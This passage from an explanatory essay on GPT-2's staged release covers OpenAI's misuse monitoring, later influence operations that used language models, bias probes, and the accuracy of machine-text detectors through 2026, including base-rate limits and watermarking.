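Each copy of GPT-2 quickly picked up the vocabulary of its source texts, and its arguments were fairly consistent with them. In one of the groupings, however, the white supremacist material stood out less clearly than the rest. The copies also sometimes argued for the wrong side, apparently because the source texts set out opponents' views before attacking them.

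The test showed that GPT-2 could imitate extremist writing, but not that the imitations would convince or recruit anyone. CTEC acknowledged that vocabulary is a rough proxy for ideology. In August, Solaiman and colleagues had cited CTEC as saying that fine-tuning tended to make GPT-2's text seem more human, but CTEC's October paper contained no survey of readers and listed one as future work. The paper also included a small test of the GROVER detector.

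### Looking for misuse

OpenAI also looked for people who were actually planning to misuse GPT-2. It divided them into three tiers by skill and resources:

- **People with few skills or resources**, acting out of ideology or curiosity. The report's example is the users who taught Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay to post offensive messages in 2016.
- **People with moderate programming skills**, who could build a working tool such as a spam generator.
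- **Advanced persistent threats**, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for states.

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. Those involved showed little technical understanding. OpenAI found a few explicit plans to misuse the model, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Programmers had built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord. OpenAI saw little immediate risk from these bots, although malicious groups could also have used them. In November it reported some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had acted on it.

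This monitoring was best at covering the least dangerous people. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe. They knew that several governments had experimented with it. OpenAI did not disclose exactly how it monitored the forums, because its targets could then have moved elsewhere. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how thorough the search was.

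The search also covered only a short period in which any of the larger models was public. Until late August, only the two smallest models were available, and both wrote less coherent text than the models OpenAI was worried about, so the absence of misuse up to that point is weak evidence about the larger ones. The 774M model had been out for only eleven weeks when OpenAI released the full model.

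The August report nonetheless concluded that OpenAI had seen "minimal potential for misuse". This was too strong, because monitoring forums can show whether people are planning misuse but not whether misuse is possible. The same report's overview referred more carefully to "minimal evidence of misuse". The November version changed the conclusion to "minimal evidence of planned misuse", which matches what OpenAI had looked for. By then OpenAI also had CTEC's results, which showed that GPT-2 could be misused.

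### What happened later

Influence operations eventually used language models, but the evidence took years to appear. In September 2021, Breaking Defense (2021) reported on research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology into how governments and other groups could use such models to expand disinformation campaigns. The security company Mandiant had just exposed an alleged Chinese operation with hundreds of fake accounts in seven languages. The researchers did not explicitly link machine-written text to that operation or any other known one.

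By 2024 OpenAI was documenting cases itself. One covert campaign, Spamouflage, used OpenAI's models in late 2023 to write articles accusing Japan of polluting the sea with wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant. In April 2024 it posted comments attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident. One account posted the first comment and a cluster of others replied, but OpenAI saw no real accounts join in. Another operation, Stop News, posted tweets with AI-generated text and images that August, and OpenAI noted that they received few comments, shares and likes.

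These cases confirm OpenAI's February 2019 prediction that people would use language models for covert propaganda and fake social media posts. They also support Delip Rao's argument that month that poor writing rarely held propagandists back, since both campaigns had fluent text but almost no audience. Two cases are too few to settle whether he was right, especially since a campaign that attracts real readers may be harder to recognise as fake.

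None of these accounts identifies GPT-2 as the tool. This is limited evidence that GPT-2 was harmless, because OpenAI can investigate suspicious customers when a model runs on its own computers, but anyone with GPT-2's weights can use the model in private. GPT-2's age doesn't rule it out either, because influence operations also use older tools. Many of the Stop News accounts had profile pictures that seemed to come from an older kind of image generator. Influence operations had used it since at least 2019, and it remained popular because the pictures were easy to download.

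### Bias

A language model can also cause harm that nobody intends. If its training text associates a group with crime, the model may repeat the association in a story or a chatbot's reply. Solaiman and colleagues tested GPT-2 for bias by gender, race, religion and language. They gave it the beginning of a sentence, collected at least 100 continuations, and sorted them by hand, for example into male, female and genderless.

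When prompted with "The criminal", GPT-2 mostly described a man. Victims were also slightly more often men. Male victims were more often shot, beaten or stabbed, while female victims more often suffered sexual or domestic abuse. Suspects in police descriptions were usually white or black. Text about God was strongly Christian, although some of it shifted to Nietzsche or video games.

The language test used a Bangla sentence meaning "Every day I eat two bananas." GPT-2 usually continued in English or a mixture of languages, and any Bangla it produced was gibberish. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI had filtered out documents that were less than half English.

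Solaiman and colleagues suggested that some of these patterns might reflect the real world. Men made up 73% of people arrested in the United States in 2017, and black people made up 27% of arrests but 13% of the population. But GPT-2 was trained on web pages, not arrest records. To find out whether it copied, exaggerated or weakened the associations in its training data, the researchers would have had to count them in that data too.

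The 774M and full models showed no statistically significant difference, except that the full model more often replied in Bangla or related languages, though still not coherently. However, with about 100 continuations per model, two shares near 50% would have to differ by about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate change.

The results also depend on wording. Solaiman and colleagues noted that "lawbreaker" might produce different results from "suspect", and that researchers had no standard way to measure bias. OpenAI called the probes "not comprehensive" and used them to write a model card, a short document that warns users about a model's limitations. In February, OpenAI had listed biased, deceptive and abusive language among its reasons for withholding the larger models. Withholding them longer would have kept biased text out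 of some products but made the bias harder for outsiders to study.

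## What the reports found about detecting GPT-2's text

Much of the harm that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 depended on readers mistaking its text for human writing. If a website could reliably recognise synthetic comments, it could remove them, and publishing the model would be less risky. OpenAI measured how well its May and November detectors worked.

### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detectors learn from word frequencies. OpenAI's version, which Clark, Radford and Wu published in May, counts the single words and two-word phrases in a text and gives more weight to those that few other texts contain. It learns which words and phrases suggest synthetic text by training on examples of GPT-2's output and human-written web pages.

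Another approach uses GPT-2 to compute how probable the whole text is, then classifies the text by whether that probability is above or below a threshold.

The most elaborate approach is to fine-tune a language model as a classifier. OpenAI built its November detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a Facebook model designed to analyse text rather than write it, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from web pages written by people.

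The results depend on how GPT-2 picked its words, and OpenAI tested three sampling methods. Suppose the model gives five possible next words probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%:

- At temperature 1, it can pick any of the five, at exactly those rates.
- With top-k sampling and k = 2, only the first two remain. OpenAI used k = 40.
- Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable words until their total reaches a set share. With a share of 90%, the first three remain, because the first two reach only 80%.

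Clark and colleagues tested the word-frequency detector on equal numbers of human and synthetic texts, so guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy was as follows:

| Model that wrote the text | Temperature 1 | Top-k 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 124M | 88% | 97% |
| 355M | 89% | 95% |
| 774M | 77% | 94% |
| 1.5 billion | 74% | 93% |

Text from larger models was harder to detect, but at temperature 1 most of the drop in detection accuracy came between the 355M and 774M versions. The Cornell readers' credibility ratings also rose most between those two versions. Both results suggest that the August release of the 774M model mattered more than the final release of the 1.5B model in November.

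Solaiman and colleagues found that the probability method was 83–85% accurate on top-k text, which was worse than a method that counted words. The RoBERTa detector was about 95% accurate on the full model's text.

Short texts were harder to classify. Clark and colleagues found that accuracy was about 15% lower on texts of 500 characters, roughly a long paragraph. The short public comments that worried Eric Zelikman in February were therefore among the hardest to detect. Accuracy also fell on product reviews generated by a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2, but about half of that drop was because the reviews were shorter than web pages.

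### When the sampling method changes

A detector that had learned from one sampling method could fail completely on another. The November report gives these results for RoBERTa detectors on the full model's text:

| Text the detector learned from | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Accuracy on top-k 40 | Accuracy on nucleus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k 40 | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| Nucleus | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

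The top-k detector was almost perfect on top-k text but no better than chance on text sampled at temperature 1. Top-k sampling removes rare words, so the detector probably learns to treat their absence as a sign of machine-written text. Text sampled at temperature 1 includes rare words, so the detector classifies it as human. Clark and colleagues had noticed a related reversal in May. GPT-2 assigned higher probability to top-k text than to human text, but lower probability to text sampled at temperature 1.

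Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, independently found the same pattern using text from the 774M model and detectors based on Google's BERT. Their detector trained on top-k text scored 90% on top-k text but 44% on text generated at temperature 1. On average, it gave the temperature 1 test texts a 14.5% chance of being synthetic, although half of them were synthetic.

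Training detectors on nucleus samples worked better in both experiments. Nucleus sampling removes some improbable words but keeps many more of them than top-k sampling does, and Ippolito and colleagues describe it as a compromise between top-k and unrestricted sampling. A detector trained on nucleus samples probably cannot rely on the absence of improbable words and has to find signs common to text from all three methods.

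### Why 95% is too low

An accuracy of 95% sounds high, but most texts on a typical website are human. Suppose a site receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are synthetic, and its detector is wrong about 5% of each group. It catches 95 of the synthetic texts. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 human texts, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged texts are synthetic:

95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

A moderator who deleted everything the detector flagged would delete about five human texts for every synthetic one.

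OpenAI thought a working detector would need accuracy of 99.9% or higher. If 100 of 10,000 texts are synthetic, a detector with 99.9% accuracy catches essentially all 100 and wrongly flags about 10 human texts, so about 91% of its flags are correct. Even that accuracy may not be enough if synthetic text is rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 texts are synthetic, the detector flags about 10 synthetic texts and 10 human ones, so about half of its flags are wrong.

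OpenAI said in November that its detector was not accurate enough to use alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement, public education and metadata (information about a message other than its wording).

### Exposing a network of accounts

A detector that rarely flags human text can be useful even if it misses most synthetic text. The Middlebury researchers at CTEC made this point after their small test of the GROVER detector. They ran its public web version on text from their extremist copies of GPT-2, a kind of text it had not been trained on. It caught far less of this text than of ordinary GPT-2 output, but it labelled nearly all the human-written text correctly.

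CTEC argued that a detector that misses most synthetic posts could still expose an account or a network of accounts. Suppose it flags 2% of synthetic posts and 0.1% of human ones. It would flag about 20 of 1,000 posts from a synthetic network, but only about one of 1,000 human posts. An investigator could not tell which of the network's other 980 posts were synthetic, but would have good reason to look more closely at the network.

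This reasoning depends on a reliable estimate of how often the detector flags human text, and CTEC's sample was too small to provide one. It also works only if the errors are spread across many people. If one person's ordinary style resembles machine writing, the detector may flag that person repeatedly, and the flags will look like evidence of a campaign. CTEC thought that detecting fake extremist text in real time was still unrealistic.

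### What people and machines notice

People were poor at recognising GPT-2's text without help. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) tested a tool that shows readers how predictable each word is. A language model ranks every possible word at each point in the text, and the tool colours the actual word green if it ranked in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple if lower. Human writing has more red and purple words than generated text. In GPT-2's story about unicorns, no generated word was purple and very few were red.

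Thirty-five students judged five texts without the tool's colours and five with them, with 90 seconds per round. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Three of every five texts were synthetic, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%, more than the students averaged without the tool. The students also had a short tutorial between the rounds and always used the tool second, so the tutorial and practice may explain part of the improvement. The GPT-2 texts were generated with a setting that favours probable words, which makes them easier for this tool to detect.

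Ippolito and colleagues later tried a similar measure of word ranks as an automatic detector, and it performed close to chance. Gehrmann and colleagues had used children's books, newspaper articles and scientific abstracts as their human texts, while Ippolito and colleagues used web pages like those in GPT-2's training data, which are harder to tell from its output. A detector's score therefore depends on the human writing in the test as well as on the model.

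Ippolito and colleagues also compared people with machines. Untrained online workers did no better than chance. University students who had first discussed ten examples together were right about 71% of the time, and the best of them reached 85% or more. The students and the BERT detectors had trouble with different texts:

| Sampling method | Detector's accuracy | Students' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
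| Top-k 40 | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus | 81% | 77% |
| Temperature 1 | 79% | 71% |

Top-k text was the easiest for the detector and the hardest for the students. Removing improbable words prevents many of the odd choices that people notice, but it leaves the vocabulary too narrow, which a machine can measure. People were better at spotting errors of meaning, as in a passage that called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital". Ippolito and colleagues used only 50 passages from each method and treated nucleus and temperature 1 text as equally hard for people.

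These results support OpenAI's advice to combine human and automatic checks. They also make the Cornell surveys harder to interpret, because text that readers find more credible is not necessarily harder to detect.

### The case for metadata

Solaiman and colleagues thought detection based on wording alone would eventually fail, because a perfect language model would produce text with the same statistical patterns as human writing. Platforms can also check how long someone took to write a message, how many accounts share an internet address and how those accounts are connected. A network that posts thousands of comments from a few addresses looks suspicious whether a person or a model wrote them. Platforms already used such signals against spam and human propagandists, as Delip Rao had pointed out in February.

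Metadata offered some reassurance about releasing GPT-2, since better prose does not hide a suspicious pattern of accounts. But it mainly helps the companies that hold it. A teacher with one essay, or a reader with one article, usually has only the text. Solaiman and colleagues expected that more organisations, including schools, might have to start tracking metadata, but acknowledged that this would not solve the whole problem.

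### Does releasing a generator help defenders?

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) argued that detection was a reason to publish language models. They trained several detectors on real news and 5,000 GROVER articles. GROVER detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. The paper suggests that a generator is good at recognising its own text because it can tell where the sampling method cut off improbable words. If laboratories keep strong generators private, defenders lose their best detectors, while a determined adversary can still train a generator. Zellers put the cost of training the largest GROVER at $35,000.

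The comparison exaggerates the advantage specific to GROVER, because the detector that scored 92% was also much larger than the others. Against articles from the largest generator, the 355M version of GROVER scored 79.5%, while GPT-2 and BERT models of about the same size scored 70.1% and 68.0%. More than half of GROVER's lead over GPT-2 therefore came from size.

Defenders also do not always need the generator's weights. OpenAI built its best detector from RoBERTa and used GPT-2 only to supply examples like those it had published in May. When Zellers and colleagues had only a few dozen to a few hundred articles from the largest GROVER, adding articles from the smaller 355M version raised detection accuracy from about 50% to about 78%. This favours releasing small models early, as OpenAI did. But researchers with the weights can generate whatever examples they need, while a fixed set covers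 only the sampling methods its publisher chose. The failures at temperature 1 show how much the sampling method matters.

Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing generators helps defence, but said that it also enables misuse and that the defences are "not impenetrable". OpenAI faced a similar trade-off with its RoBERTa detector. It admitted that releasing the detector would help adversaries avoid detection, but released it anyway to support research.

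### Detection in 2025 and 2026

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that evaluations after 2019 found the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector to be well below 95%, and that OpenAI released newer detectors but withdrew them as problems with accuracy and bias persisted. Many major American and British universities now warn staff against automated detectors, but two-thirds of American teachers said in a 2024 survey that they used them regularly.

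The best detectors are now much better. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose language models by simply asking them who wrote a text. In a sample that included AI-edited writing, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) identified the writer correctly 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) 94%. In a larger test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

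In the earlier example, a detector with an error rate of 0.01% on human text would catch 97 of the 100 synthetic texts and wrongly flag about one human text. It would miss more synthetic text than OpenAI's 99.9% target allows, but nearly all its flags would be correct.

These results have limits. One author works for Pangram's maker and another for Google DeepMind. Accuracy was lower on human writing that an AI had edited, at around 80% for the best models. On news articles newer than the models, the language models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human, though some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that some other detectors set to flag 1% of human texts flag far more after someone alters those texts.

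In November 2019 OpenAI forecast that detection would become harder as models grew. This was true within the GPT-2 family, but the best detectors have so far scored higher on text from much larger models, at least when it is unedited. The tests used different texts, so the scores are not directly comparable. Detectors have also grown. OpenAI's had at most 355 million parameters, and Desai and colleagues found that a language model's accuracy as a detector increased closely in line with its general ability. The forecast may still hold for a detector that does not improve.

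The new results also support part of the GROVER argument, since strong generators have become strong detectors. But the makers of the best detectors keep the weights private, and defenders can use these models without having the weights.

Watermarking would avoid the need to guess from style. The company running a model slightly changes how the model picks words, leaving a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a matching program can detect. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports that OpenAI has not publicly released such a tool, citing the risk of stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers. Watermarking would have done little to prevent misuse of GPT-2, because anyone with the weights could have run the model without the watermark.
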